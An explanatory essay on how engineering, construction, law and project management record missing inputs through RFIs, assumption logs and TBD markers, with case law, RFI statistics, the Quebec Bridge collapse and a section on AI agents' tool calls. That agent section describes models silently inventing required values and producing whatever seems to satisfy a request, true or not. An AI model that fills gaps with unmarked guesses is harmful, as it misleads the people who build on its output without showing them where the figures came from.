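# Assumption logs, requests for information and TBD markers: how professions handle missing inputs, and what AI agents could adopt

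## Missing inputs and the ways to handle them

Engineers, builders, consultants and lawyers often have to start work before they have all the facts they need. Each profession has established written conventions for handling missing facts, such as numbered questions to whoever can answer, lists of assumptions, "TBD" (to be determined) in a specification, and empty square brackets in a draft contract. These conventions let work continue while showing later readers which parts depend on unconfirmed information. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model, now do some of the same work and face the same problem.

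### A mezzanine with no floor load

A warehouse owner asks a structural engineer to design a storage mezzanine, a raised steel platform inside an existing building. The brief gives the dimensions, the position of the stairs and a deadline, but not the floor load, which is the weight of goods and people that each square foot must carry. Most of the design depends on that number, including the depth of the beams, the size of the columns, the bolts and the footings.

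An engineer who has to assume a floor's design load can be off by a factor of two by choosing the wrong kind of storage. New York City's *Structural Design* (2022), the chapter of the city's building code on loads, sets a minimum of 125 pounds per square foot (psf, about 6 kN/m²) for light storage and 250 psf for heavy storage, and requires more if the anticipated goods make it necessary. The minimum for an office floor is 50 psf.

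The engineer can ask the owner, pick a number and record it as an assumption before carrying on, leave a marked blank, or pick a number and say nothing. In construction, asking the owner usually means sending a request for information (RFI), a numbered written question that stays on record with its reply.

| Response | What the drawing shows | What the next reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Floor live load: awaiting reply to RFI 7", later "250 psf, per owner's reply to RFI 7" | Whether an answer exists, and who gave it |
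| Assume and record | "Floor live load: 125 psf (assumed, owner to confirm)" | There is a number to work with, and nobody has confirmed it |
| Leave a marked blank | "Floor live load: TBD" | There is no number yet, so nobody can size the steel |
| Guess silently | "Floor live load: 125 psf" | Nothing about where the number came from |

The recorded assumption and the silent guess contain the same number and lead to the same beams, and differ only by a few words in brackets. In real calculation sheets, a single word can mark an assumption. PCS Structural's *BPLC Properties Mezz Framing* (2025), a sheet for a mezzanine in Washington State, lists the floor's dead load (its permanent weight, as opposed to the live load of people and goods) as 5 psf, followed by the word "Assumed".

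Those few words are also easy to lose. New York City requires the drawings to show the live load that the engineer used, but a bare "125 psf" meets that requirement no matter who chose the figure. The City of Bellevue's *International Building Code Section 1607.3 amended to add subsection 1607.3.1* (2020), a local rule in Washington State, requires owners of commercial and industrial buildings to post floor design loads above 125 psf on durable signs. If the engineer had guessed 250 psf, a warehouse worker who read the sign ten years later would have no reason to doubt the figure.

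The four responses can also combine. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents go about everyday tasks, sorts agents by whether they ask the user questions before their first answer, after it, at both points or never. An engineer who asks only afterwards sends the question along with a drawing that already has a number or a blank in it. The engineer could also leave the load note off the drawing altogether, which is arguably worse than writing "TBD" because a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

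### What counts as a gap

The terms need exact definitions, because people use most of them loosely.

- A *gap* is an input that the work needs and that nobody has given to the person or agent doing it.
- An *assumption* is a statement that someone treats as true so that work can go on, though nobody has confirmed it.
- A *placeholder* is a visible mark standing where a value or wording is missing or not settled.
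- A *silent guess* is a value that someone supplies to fill a gap, with no sign that nobody provided it.

An input is missing if whoever is doing the work doesn't have it, even if someone else does. The warehouse owner, for example, may know that the mezzanine is for ceramic tiles. Whether a guess is silent depends only on what the document shows, so an engineer who never noticed that the load was missing makes the same silent guess, a bare "125 psf", as one who noticed and guessed. A guess can also be implicit, with no value written down. Song and colleagues describe a travel plan that works only for someone with a car. The user, who relies on public transport, discovers this after booking the accommodation.

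A missing input differs from an ambiguous one. If the brief had asked for a floor "for normal storage", the engineer would have had words to interpret and could have asked the owner whether they meant light or heavy storage. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents, has separate versions for the two conditions. In one task, the full instruction asks for a count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with missing information names the file but doesn't say what the user wants done with it.

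English contract law separates the two as well. In January 2012 Marks and Spencer ended a lease partway through a quarter for which it had already paid the full rent of £309,172.25 plus tax. The lease ran to some 70 pages but had no clause on refunding rent for the unused weeks. In *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company (Jersey)* (2015), the UK Supreme Court declined to add one. Lord Neuberger wrote that construing the words in a contract and implying additional words are "different processes governed by different rules". Lord Hoffmann had argued in an earlier case that the only question is what a reasonable reader would take the whole document to mean. The mezzanine example partly supports that view, since the word "storage" in the brief already rules out an office load. Rereading the brief may settle an ambiguity like that one, but it can't show whether to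 use 125 or 250, because the brief doesn't give the figure.

Assumptions have neighbours too. A known fact has someone behind it who was in a position to know, such as the owner replying in writing or a technician who weighed a pallet. An assumption does the same job in the arithmetic without that person. A risk is an event that may or may not happen, such as a later tenant stacking engine parts on the platform. The two get mixed up because a false assumption usually creates a risk. But the engineer can ring the owner today and check an assumption about the goods, whereas all anyone can do about a future tenant is estimate the odds and prepare. (The border is thin where the assumption is itself about the future, for instance what the owner means to store next year.)

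A design decision is a choice that belongs to the engineer, such as using fewer, deeper beams. An assumption differs because someone else could show that it is wrong. The owner could say that an assumed load of 125 psf is incorrect, but could only dislike the choice of deep beams.

### Defaults and inventions

Some missing values can be filled in from a rulebook without asking anyone. A publisher's house style, for example, settles whether an author writes "organise" or "organize". Such a default is legitimate when someone with authority has set it in advance for cases where nobody specifies a value, and when the case at hand falls under it. An invented value meets neither condition. *Structural Calculations For Red Dot Mezzanine Evaluation*, another set of calculations from Washington State, lists the site class (the type of ground, which matters in earthquake design) as "D - Default". It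 also leaves out wind load and gives the reason, which is that the structure stands indoors. Readers can see the basis for both choices.

The code minimum for storage only partly settles a missing load. New York City requires engineers to design for the maximum load expected from the intended use, and treats its table of loads as a lower limit. The table's 125 psf is therefore the least the law allows for light storage, and the load this owner will put on this platform is still unknown. An engineer who enters 125 psf because the brief gives no load has met the minimum for light storage but has also made an assumption, and the drawing should show both. The code handles missing information about dead loads more directly, by requiring the city's buildings commissioner to approve the values when the engineer has no definite information on the weight of materials.

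### Two hard cases

Some defaults are so common that people don't think to record them. A drawing may give a shaft's diameter as 100 mm without stating a temperature, although metal expands when it warms. *20 °C* (Doiron, 2007), a history of the reference temperature for industrial measurement, gives the expansion of steel as about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius and that of brass as about 24. Between 0 °C and 20 °C, 100 mm of steel therefore grows by 0.024 mm and 100 mm of brass by 0.048 mm, enough to spoil a close fit between the two.

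Leaving the temperature unstated does no harm today, because in April 1931 the International Committee for Weights and Measures adopted 20 °C for all such dimensions. The international standard, ISO 1, still has that value, and Phillips, Shakarji and colleagues explain that its 2016 edition lets designers specify a different temperature where they need one. Before 1931, an unstated temperature could mean several different values. The official metric reference was 0 °C, and British practice was 62 °F. The gauge blocks of C. E. Johansson, which American factories used as master references, were correct at 66 °F, and an official of the US Bureau of Standards wrote that he had no idea where that figure came from. The Bureau had moved its own gauges to 68 °F (20 °C) when the United States entered the First World War, but in 1922 the instrument maker W. & L. E. Gurley wrote to it believing that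 the standard was 62 °F. Doiron adds that the difference between 62 and 68 °F was not serious at the manufacturing tolerances of the day.

So a missing temperature was a gap in 1915 but is not one now, because both sides have a rule to look up. Obviousness to the writer is a poor test, since Gurley presumably found 62 °F obvious. Lawyers have a better one, an old test that the UK Supreme Court quotes. It imagines an officious bystander who suggests a clause while the parties are still bargaining. The clause goes without saying only if both parties would have cut the bystander off with "Oh, of course!" By the definitions above, a default counts as given if it is in a written rule that covers the work. A value that rests only on a trade's habits is a silent guess, although probably harmless until the drawing reaches somebody outside the trade.

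The other hard case is when the engineer infers a value from context and is probably right. For example, the engineer may have designed a mezzanine for the same owner last year, at 125 psf, and expect this one to hold the same goods. Writing "125 psf" with no comment is still a silent guess, even if the owner would have given the same figure, because a reader can't see where the value came from.

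People infer things constantly, so an engineer who marked every inference would hide the one doubtful load among fifty trivial notes. There has to be a threshold, and the UK Supreme Court offers a usable one in a passage taken from an earlier judgment by Sir Thomas Bingham. A court may not add a term to a contract merely because the parties would probably have agreed to it. The term must be the only possible solution, or the one the parties would without doubt have chosen. Last year's load fails that test, because 250 psf remains a real possibility. Judges are strict partly because an added term binds people who never agreed to it, and an unmarked number has a similar effect on whoever builds from the drawing. The engineer also has an easy option that the court lacks, which is to write "as for last year's mezzanine, owner to confirm".

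### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model takes in text and continues it a small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to how likely it is to follow everything before it. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its context and tools and runs its actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines a harness by four parts: a loop of reasoning, acting and observing, an interface to tools, management of the model's context, and controls that work whether or not the model follows its instructions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes asking for information among an agent's options at each step, along with continuing,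 checking its progress and stopping.

A *tool call* is a structured request to run a particular function with particular values. A developer describes the function's name, purpose and required values in advance. The model writes the name and values, and the software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a guide for developers, uses a weather function that requires a location. When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the call contains "San Francisco, CA". When the user asks only "What's the weather?", the model may ask where, but it may also "guess values you didn't supply", and the guide's sample call contains "New York, NY". The two calls have the same form, and nothing in the second marks the city as a guess. The first call also contains something the user didn't supply, the "CA". Bingham's threshold separates these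 two additions reasonably well, because for practical purposes an American user could mean only one San Francisco, while New York is one of thousands of cities the user could have meant.

The made-up city comes out as smoothly as the real one because the model produces both in the same way. If the brief contains "250 psf", the model is very likely to write 250 after "storage live load". If it doesn't, the model is still likely to write 125 because of the calculation sheets in its training data, and the sentence reads just as well. A person copying a number from a brief has usually found the page, or has at least had a chance to notice that it's missing, but text generation has no such built-in pause. The form of the call adds pressure, since a required field has to hold something and can't be left empty cleanly unless the developer has allowed for "unknown". Macedo observes that language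 models, when pressed for an answer, tend to produce whatever seems to satisfy the request, true or not.

Suppose an agent working from the mezzanine brief has a tool that sizes beams from a span, a dead load and a live load. The agent invents a live load of 125 and enters it. The tool correctly calculates a beam for that load, and the agent puts the beam in its report. The result depends on an invented number, but a reader who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

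Rejecting every value that has no visible source would also reject some correct ones. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each value in a tool call as a source plus a transformation. The model may copy the source, change its format or infer something new from it, and a correct value can come from any of these or from a default in the function's description. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) proposes checking that each value has support in the user's request or in earlier results, while allowing for values the model is supposed to generate, such as the body of an email. *SAP* (2026), a method for producing training data, attaches a source label to every value, including a label for values the model created itself, which would have identified the 125.

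An agent can also fill the gap with a stated assumption, if the people who set it up allow this. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2* recommends telling the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them, and check with the user before doing anything irreversible. It also describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the mezzanine example, such an agent could ask the owner about the load, lay out the stairs and guardrails in the meantime, and size the beams on a stated assumption of 125 psf. It would not order any steel until the owner had replied.

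## Requests for information in construction

Builders work from drawings and specifications (written requirements for materials and workmanship) that someone else prepared. On any sizable job, these documents leave things out, and the builder often has no right to supply what's missing. Caddell Construction, a general contractor, sued the US government over the steel frame of a hospital in Memphis. In *Caddell Construction Co., Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Futey (2007) wrote that the contractor could not "fill in the blanks". Neither Caddell nor its steel fabricator had anyone on the project who could alter the frame and be sure it would still survive an earthquake.

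Builders ask for missing information in writing, through a request for information (RFI). *Best Practices from WisDOT Mega and ARRA Projects* (Tadt, Hanna and Whited, 2012), a study for Wisconsin's highway department, lists vague specifications, plans that contradict the specifications, and unforeseen site conditions among the common reasons for sending an RFI.

### One question from start to finish

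Suppose the mezzanine engineer has sized the beams for 125 psf but left the load note off the drawing. The contractor building the platform has to order floor panels, and the drawing calls for panels "to suit the design live load". The contractor searches the drawings, the specification and the replies to earlier questions, but finds no load. The contractor then sends RFI 7, shown here with invented dates and drawing numbers.

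| Field | RFI 7 |
|---|---|
| From and to | Contractor to structural engineer, with a copy to the owner |
| Date sent | 2 March |
| Reference | Drawing S-201, note 4 |
| Question | Note 4 requires floor panels to suit the design live load. The drawings and specification give no value. What is the floor live load? |
| Proposed answer | 125 psf (light storage), the load behind the contractor's price for the panels |
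| Reply needed by | 12 March, the last day for ordering panels |
| Effect on cost and time | None at 125 psf. A higher load means thicker panels, at extra cost, and two more weeks for delivery |
| Reply, 10 March | 250 psf. The owner confirms that the platform will hold ceramic tiles. The beams also change: see revised drawing S-201 |

The engineer can use the reference to find the right note quickly, and the date shows when waiting will start to cost money. The owner can see from the line on cost and time that the answer may make the project more expensive or delay it.

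The proposed answer is the most useful field on the form and also the riskiest. It saves work, because an engineer who agrees can reply in one word. But 125 psf looks reasonable, and this engineer has already guessed the same number and, if busy, could write "confirmed" without calling the owner. The project would then have an official reply based only on two people's guesses. A good reply therefore also gives the number's source, as the reply to RFI 7 does by citing the owner.

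The contractor keeps an RFI log with one line for each question, typically giving its number, subject, dates of sending and reply, due date, and who has the question now. RFI 7 closes on 10 March. If it had still been unanswered after its due date of 12 March, anyone reading the log could have seen that it was late and who had it. A phone call would have been quicker but would have left no such record. After the walkways of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981, the engineer and the steel fabricator disagreed over whether a call about a design change had taken place.

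The answer to RFI 7 makes the platform more expensive, but an RFI can't change a contract price. The contractor needs a change order for that, which is a signed amendment to the work, the price or the completion date. Keeping the two separate lets the RFI close as soon as the engineer answers it, even if the owner and contractor are still arguing about the cost of thicker panels. Some contracts make this separation explicit. Law Insider's *Reporting Inconsistencies* reproduces a clause from a public district's building contract, under which the contractor gets no change in price or time solely because it sent an RFI.

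### The duty to ask

Many American building contracts include the American Institute of Architects' standard general conditions, *AIA Document A201* (2017). It requires the contractor to study and compare the contract documents before starting each part of the work, and to promptly report any error, inconsistency or omission it finds as a request for information (RFI). The contractor reads the drawings as a builder and doesn't have to check the design as an engineer would. The architect must answer RFIs in writing, within the agreed time limit or, if there is none, with reasonable promptness. A contractor who finds an omission and doesn't report it has to pay the costs that a report would have avoided.

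The public district's clause is harsher because it also makes the contractor liable for omissions that the contractor missed but would have noticed with normal diligence. An unnoticed gap and a deliberate guess look the same on a drawing. They have different consequences for the contractor under the American Institute of Architects' wording, but mostly the same consequences under the district's.

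American courts have created a similar duty for companies that bid for government work. Judges normally read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which in public construction means the government. The Department of Justice's *73. Ambiguities*, a page in its manual for government lawyers, describes an exception for a "patent" ambiguity, one so obvious that a reasonable contractor would notice it. A contractor who wants to rely on its own reading of such a term has to try to clear it up before bidding.

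In the leading construction case, Beacon Construction built 275 homes for the federal Public Housing Administration at Presque Isle, Maine. The first sentence of the specification for weatherstripping (metal strips that seal the edges of doors and windows) began by mentioning only entrance doors, but went on to require a tight seal on windows too. On one drawing, a large red arrow ran from a note about the strips to a window. Beacon fitted strips only to the doors. It said that nobody in the trade weatherstripped windows that would be covered by storm windows, even in Maine. After the project was finished, tenants complained of draughts, and the government hired another firm to weatherstrip the windows and withheld the cost, $16,144.81, from Beacon.

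In *Beacon Construction Company of Massachusetts v. United States* (1963), Judge Davis saw merit in both readings of the specification and didn't choose between them. He held that a bidder who finds an obvious omission, inconsistency or discrepancy of significance must consult the government "if he intends to bridge the crevasse in his own favor". Beacon's president had noticed the problem at once, and under the contract bidders were supposed to take discrepancies to the government. Beacon hadn't done so, and it lost its claim for the money. Its window suppliers had raised the matter with the architects before Beacon signed, but under the invitation to bid, any official interpretation would come as a written addendum to the specifications, and Beacon had never asked for one.

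Unlike Beacon, which had wording to misread, Space Corporation was missing a drawing when it bid to make shipping containers for Pershing missiles. It received about 1,500 drawings in August 1962, and its chief estimator soon noticed that the one for a monitoring device was not included. The company had made containers for other missiles, so the estimator put the device at $35 a unit and continued with the bid. After winning the contract, the company got the drawing, called the manufacturer and learned that the device cost $410. It asked the government for the $375 difference on every container.

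The agenda for a meeting with the government before the award asked whether any drawings were missing. The estimator brought up other drawings that lacked detail, but not this one. The company later argued that the missing drawing made the contract ambiguous and that bidders don't have to ask about every ambiguity. Judge Kunzig (1972) rejected this argument in *Space Corp. v. United States* because the omission was obvious, the estimator knew about it, and bidders must ask about obvious omissions even when, as here, no clause in the contract requires it.

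The $35 was a silent guess, and a tempting one because it was based on similar jobs, much like carrying over the load from last year's mezzanine. Kunzig thought the company's experience counted against it. Its earlier containers had measured humidity, and later ones measured temperature as well. The company had seen the devices grow more complex with each contract, so it had good reason to expect another change, and the new device had to detect shocks. The question would also have been easy to answer. The missing drawing didn't explain how the device worked, but it named the manufacturer, and one call produced the price.

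A contractor has a duty to ask about a gap that is sufficiently obvious. *New Federal Circuit Guidance Regarding Patent and Latent Ambiguities*, from the law firm Blank Rome, quotes an appeal court's test, under which a gap is patent if reasonable and customary care would have revealed it. What the contractor noticed isn't decisive. In *Newsom v. United States* (1982), Judge Smith described obviousness as a point along a spectrum. The court first decides whether the problem was glaring enough to create a duty to ask. It considers whether the contractor's interpretation was reasonable only if there was no such duty, so a contractor who should have asked can't win by showing that the guess was sensible.

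Expecting a useless answer does not excuse a bidder from asking either. In *Appeal of Cherry Hill Construction, Inc* (1988), a Maryland dispute over the gravel base of a retaining wall, Chairman Harrison held that a bidder must at least try to ask, and must file a protest if nobody listens.

Contractors don't have to find everything, though. *Blount Brothers Construction Company v. United States* (Court of Claims, 1965) concerned a Navy test basin measuring 322 feet by 202. The specification didn't state whether any of the concrete floor could rest on soil or all of it had to rest on rock or concrete. One drawing showed concrete fill between the floor and the rock below. Another left that space empty, and the government's main witness admitted that a reader could reasonably take the empty space for earth. The contractor assumed soil, the Navy made it pour concrete at its own expense, and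 the contractor claimed $99,099. The court found in the contractor's favour, remarking that "Silent specifications coupled with imperfect drawings create an ideal climate for confusion." Beacon's president had read the one sentence that caused its problem, whereas the conflict in the basin contract showed only when somebody compared two of its 264 drawings. That difference probably explains the two results, but it is a matter of degree. A contractor can't be sure which case a judge would find more similar, so sending an RFI is the safe choice.

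Another advantage of asking is that responsibility shifts to whoever answers. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court held that a contractor who has to build to the owner's plans isn't responsible for defects in those plans. A few words can trigger the rule. ConstructionRisk's *Spearin Doctrine Applied to Design Build Contract* (2026) reports on a government drawing that told the contractor Balfour Beatty to "match existing building foundations", which were 18 inches thick. An appeals board found no promise about thickness in that note, but a federal court held that the government had warranted the 18 inches. By the same reasoning, if the reply to RFI 7 gives 250 psf and the contractor orders panels for 250 psf, the contractor shouldn't be responsible if the figure is wrong.

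The same rule gives the person answering a reason to be vague. In the Memphis hospital case, the government answered some RFIs by telling the fabricator to coordinate with the general contractor. The fabricator's side believed these replies were covering up bad drawings. Futey dismissed that theory as nonsensical because the contract made Caddell responsible for coordinating the trades. Even so, such a reply can close an RFI in the log without supplying the missing input.

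### What the counts show

The largest count of RFIs is in *Impact & Control of RFIs on Construction Projects* (2013), by the Navigant Construction Forum, a consulting firm's research arm. It covers 1,083,807 RFIs on 1,362 projects, or 796 per project and 9.9 per $1 million of project value. The first reply came in 6.4 days and the median reply in 9.7 days. A large share of the questions got no reply, so the wait for an answer was presumably longer than those figures suggest.

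The sample leans heavily towards big projects. Navigant excluded projects with fewer than 100 RFIs, so the average of 796 RFIs per project can't describe an ordinary building job, especially one as small as a mezzanine. 79% of the projects were in Australia and New Zealand, though people often quote the figures as if they applied everywhere.

Navigant's best-known figure, an average cost of $1,080 to review and answer an RFI, is also its weakest, because it comes from an informal survey. The software company Procore repeats it in *Lower the Cost of Your RFIs* and adds that RFIs could cost a project $859,680. That total is 796 RFIs at $1,080 each, so although it looks exact, it is no more reliable than the survey. At 9.9 RFIs per $1 million, $1,080 each comes to about 1% of a project's value, which is at least believable. The $1,080 also excludes the cost of idle crews and machines, which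 must be the larger part on some jobs. Whether a question is worth sending depends on how the full cost of asking compares with the cost of a wrong guess.

Sparksman (2015) took a more careful approach in *Quantifying the Time and Cost Associated with the Request for Information (RFI)*, an Australian engineering dissertation, by collecting the costs of answering RFIs from design firms' own projects. The number of RFIs tracked the project's construction value more closely than anything else. A raw count therefore mainly measures project size, and reflects the quality of the drawings less, if at all. Sparksman also sorted the RFIs by cause. The two main categories were "Insufficient Information" and "Other", which is some evidence that missing inputs matter and that firms don't label their questions very well.

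Tadt and colleagues developed a new way to classify RFIs because Wisconsin's existing codes were too vague to support conclusions. They also proposed six measures of how well a project handles RFIs, including the number per $1 million, the average response time, the percentage that lead to contract changes and the percentage that are "unjustified". On their highway projects, 13.2% of RFIs were unjustified.

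The 13.2% figure comes from projects that Tadt and colleagues chose because they finished on time, on budget and without claims. The sample was worth almost $1 billion and included more than 63 bridges and 17 interchanges. By comparison, the researchers cite national figures showing that fewer than 20% of highway projects above $5 million met their budgets and only 35% finished on time. So 13.2% is a benchmark for a job that goes well, and the figure for a troubled one could be quite different. About 87% of the RFIs on these successful projects had a good reason behind them, which also counts against treating RFIs as a symptom of failure. The journal version of the study, *Request for Information*, notes that people often cite large numbers of RFIs and slow replies as signs of a poor project.

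*Request for information frequency and their turnaround time in construction projects* (Aibinu, Carter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 168 projects in Australia and New Zealand with 53,042 RFI events, about 316 per project. Larger and more complex projects had more RFIs per day and waited longer for answers. Replies also took longer where each organisation had fewer people using the shared project software, and Aibinu and colleagues advise firms to pay more attention to staffing. RFIs came early on simple projects and later on complex ones, which is worse because more of the building already depends on the answer.

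The average of 316 is well below Navigant's 796, although an "RFI event" may not be the same unit as an RFI. The two studies aren't independent, since both drew their records from Aconex, an online platform for managing construction projects. Navigant's figures are more than ten years old, but no newer study is as large. *Assessing Quality Performance Outcomes & the Relationship with RFI and PCI Processes* (Gordon, Rawlinson and colleagues, 2023), for instance, examines how RFIs relate to the quality of the finished work at a single general contractor.

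### Padded logs and late answers

Every RFI suggests that the documents lacked something, so a long log can look like proof of a bad design, which is useful to a contractor who wants extra money. One contractor based a claim on about 4,000 RFIs, of which about 350 were real questions. The designers would have had to open every RFI to find those questions.

The Memphis case shows how a court treats such an argument when the questions are mostly genuine. Steel Service Corporation, a subcontractor to Caddell, was making the hospital's steel frame. It sent Caddell about 180 RFIs in the first month and around 300 in all. Caddell later claimed $2.8 million from the government on Steel Service's behalf, arguing that the drawings were defective and had delayed the work. Steel Service's witnesses repeatedly pointed to how many RFIs it had sent and how early it had sent them.

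Futey didn't accept that the number of RFIs proved anything. The contract obliged the companies to send RFIs when they found gaps, so sending many showed that they had done what they agreed to do. To prove that drawings are defective, a contractor has to show that they are "substantially deficient or unworkable". In this case, the detailer (the firm turning the design into drawings for the workshop) had kept drawing while its questions were outstanding, and the fabricator hadn't asked for any change orders because of the answers. Futey seems right, because if a large number of RFIs could prove that the owner was at fault, contractors would pad their logs and owners would have reason to discourage honest questions.

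Caddell also contributed to the delay. It had not yet set up an office on the site, and its project manager was working from an apartment and copying documents at a local shop. Caddell held the fabricator's questions for between a week and a month, then passed them on in bundles of up to 145. The government complained about having RFIs "dumped" on it, but still answered more than a third of them within 30 days and over 90% within 45. That is slow by Navigant's figures, but nobody could show that the government's share of the wait had done any damage. The hurry was also unnecessary, because Caddell had let the fabricator believe that it needed steel in the summer of 1996, when it would not need any until 1997. With an extra year, the detailer could have gone through the drawings and settled many of the questions before starting work.

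Owners and designers can guard against padding most simply by defining an RFI narrowly in the contract, as a question about something the documents omit, contradict or leave unclear. Requests to use a different product, samples for approval and complaints about progress then go on other forms. This rule would probably have kept most of the 4,000 RFIs out of the log.

Contracts can also require contractors to search the documents before asking a question. In Memphis the government told Caddell to check that each RFI was necessary and that the drawings didn't already contain the answer. Caddell's side argued that the contract didn't impose this duty. Futey disagreed, because coordinating the work, including the RFIs, was the general contractor's job. RFI 7 records this kind of check: "The drawings and specification give no value." But checking takes time and can become an excuse for holding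 back questions. Caddell blamed the new requirement for its delays, although more than half of the RFIs had already gone through when the government imposed it.

A contract can deal with slow answers by setting a deadline. The Memphis contract only required the government to rule "promptly" on discrepancies. Neither the contract nor earlier cases defined the word, so Futey used a definition from one of the fabricator's own witnesses, "[s]o as not to delay the work". A fixed number of days would have avoided that dispute, and the response date on each RFI can shorten the period when the work can't wait. But a deadline for the designer doesn't limit how long a contractor in the middle holds a question. The log therefore has to show when each party received the question and passed it on, and everyone who depends on the answer has to be able to read it. Caddell's log did show how long it had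 held the questions, but the fabricator's project manager first saw the log at the trial, about eleven years after sending the questions.

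## Assumption registers in engineering, planning and consulting

The reply to RFI 7 took eight days. An engineer waiting for such a reply can keep working by assuming a load and writing "125 psf (assumed, owner to confirm)" on the drawing. Anyone who reads that drawing can see that the figure is assumed, but not which other documents rely on it, who is supposed to get it confirmed, or whether anyone has tried. A project may have dozens of assumptions scattered through calculations, drawings and emails. People track them in an *assumption register*, or assumption log, which lists each assumption with its source, owner, status and what depends on it.

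### The mezzanine's row

If the mezzanine engineer had started a register along with the design, the row for the floor load might have looked like this, again with invented dates and numbers.

| Field | Entry A3 |
|---|---|
| Statement | The floor's live load is 125 psf |
| Reason | The brief gives no load, and the beam sizes are due on 13 February |
| Source | The code minimum for light storage. Nobody has asked the warehouse owner yet |
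| Owner of the entry | The project engineer, by name |
| What depends on it | Beams, columns, bolts, footings and floor panels, calculation sheets 3 to 11, drawing S-201, the contractor's price |
| How and by when to confirm | Written answer from the warehouse owner about the goods, before S-201 goes to the contractor on 20 February |
| Status | Open, 6 February |

The statement has to be one that could prove false. "Floor loads are adequate" would be no use, because nobody could check it. The reason and the source are easy to confuse, but the reason explains why the engineer had to assume anything, and the source explains why the figure is 125.

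The owner of an entry is the person responsible for getting it settled, who often isn't the person who knows the answer. If the row named only the warehouse owner, who has never seen the register, nobody would be chasing the question. A deadline is more useful when tied to an event. This one is 20 February because the contractor will start pricing steel from the drawing that day.

An entry starts as open and ends as confirmed, false or no longer needed. If the warehouse owner replies that the load is 250 psf, the engineer marks A3 as false, records the reply, and recalculates each item on the list of dependents. The row stays in the register because somebody may still have an old print of S-201. If no reply has come by 20 February, the engineer has to hold the drawing back or issue it with the load marked as provisional. Specifications have their own marks for provisional values, such as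 TBR.

### The weight of the Quebec Bridge

The list of dependents takes the most effort to fill in, so it's the field people are most likely to leave blank. The collapse of the Quebec Bridge into the St Lawrence River during construction on 29 August 1907 shows the purpose of the list. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* reports that 75 workers died and 11 people on the span survived.

A long bridge has to carry its own weight, so its designer needs to know that weight to size the parts, but the weight depends on their sizes. Designers therefore assume a weight, size the parts, calculate what those parts would weigh, and repeat until the two figures agree. F. L. Szlapka, the designing engineer of the Phoenix Bridge Company, assumed a weight for the Quebec Bridge but didn't repeat the calculation. Structure magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* traces his low figure to an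 earlier plan with a span of 1,600 feet. When the span grew to 1,800 feet, Szlapka didn't increase the estimated weight of two sections to match.

The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) attributed the collapse to the defective design of the lower chords (the large members along the bottom of the structure) near the main pier. It also found that the assumed weight, which was too low, "tended to hasten the disaster" and was far enough out to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been strong enough. The commissioners didn't much mind the error in the first estimate, since some error is more or less unavoidable, but they objected that nobody revisited it.

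Early 1905 was a good time to do so. The drawings of the anchor arm, the section between the main pier and the shore, were practically complete, and anyone who had them could have worked out its weight to within about 2%. The workshop had processed only a small part of the steel, and none of it had been erected. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer who approved the calculations, had asked Szlapka whether the weights were right, and Szlapka had answered that his best men had estimated them. Cooper also added up the loads and found that they covered the estimated weight of the bridge, but that only compared one estimate with another.

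Cooper learned of the error from an inspector's report of 1 February 1906. By then the workshop had made the whole anchor arm, and six of its panels were in place. Cooper estimated that the extra weight raised the stresses by 7 to 10%, decided that the bridge could still carry it, and let the work continue.

The company's drawing office worked out the weights of the largest pieces so that the railways could plan how to carry them, and its shipping invoices gave the actual weight of every piece. But the designers kept no running record for checking the weights assumed in the stress calculations. A register could have listed every stress calculation that depended on the assumed weight, and set the completion of the anchor-arm drawings as the point for checking it. Even that might not have been enough. The commissioners partly blamed pressure of work in the design office and Szlapka's confidence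 in the figures, and a busy, confident engineer might also skip a check listed in a register.

### Logs for projects and government models

Project managers have the loosest version of the register. The Project Management Institute's *PMI Lexicon of Project Management Terms* (2024) defines an assumption log as a project document that records all assumptions and constraints. A constraint is an imposed limit, such as the mezzanine's deadline, so the log mixes statements that could be false with fixed conditions. The definition doesn't specify any fields, so whoever keeps the log chooses them.

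That looseness makes some sense, because the main purpose is to let planning begin. The Project Management Institute's *Don't make an ass out of you and me* argues that planners must treat certain items as absolutes before they can proceed. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Basis Document* asks for more in project schedules, calling for a definition and justification of every assumption behind the original schedule, including anything the planners deliberately left out. Listing exclusions is useful because readers rarely notice omissions.

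The UK government's version came out of an expensive mistake. In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that the company First would replace Virgin in running trains on the West Coast main line. It then had to cancel the competition and refund the costs of all four bidders, which Out-Law, a legal news service, put at an estimated £40 million.

The trouble lay in a financial safeguard. A bidder could win by promising large payments to the government and then walk away if the passengers didn't come. The department therefore asked the parent companies for a loan facility, £190 million from First and £40 million from Virgin. Its policy was to make each loan big enough to keep the chance of default at or below 4.4%, using a model that ran 500 economic scenarios. The Laidlaw Inquiry, which examined what had gone wrong, found two assumptions in that model that nobody had kept straight:

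- *Prices.* The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as ordinary future pounds, which inflation would have made worth less. The loans came out too low by a factor of about 50%.
- *Growth.* The model assumed an elasticity of 1.4, a measure of how strongly ticket revenue follows the economy. The department's guidance used 1.8 for adjusting the bidders' revenues. At 1.8 some of the loans would have had to be two to three times as large, and with the loans the department actually set, the chance of default could have been about 30%.

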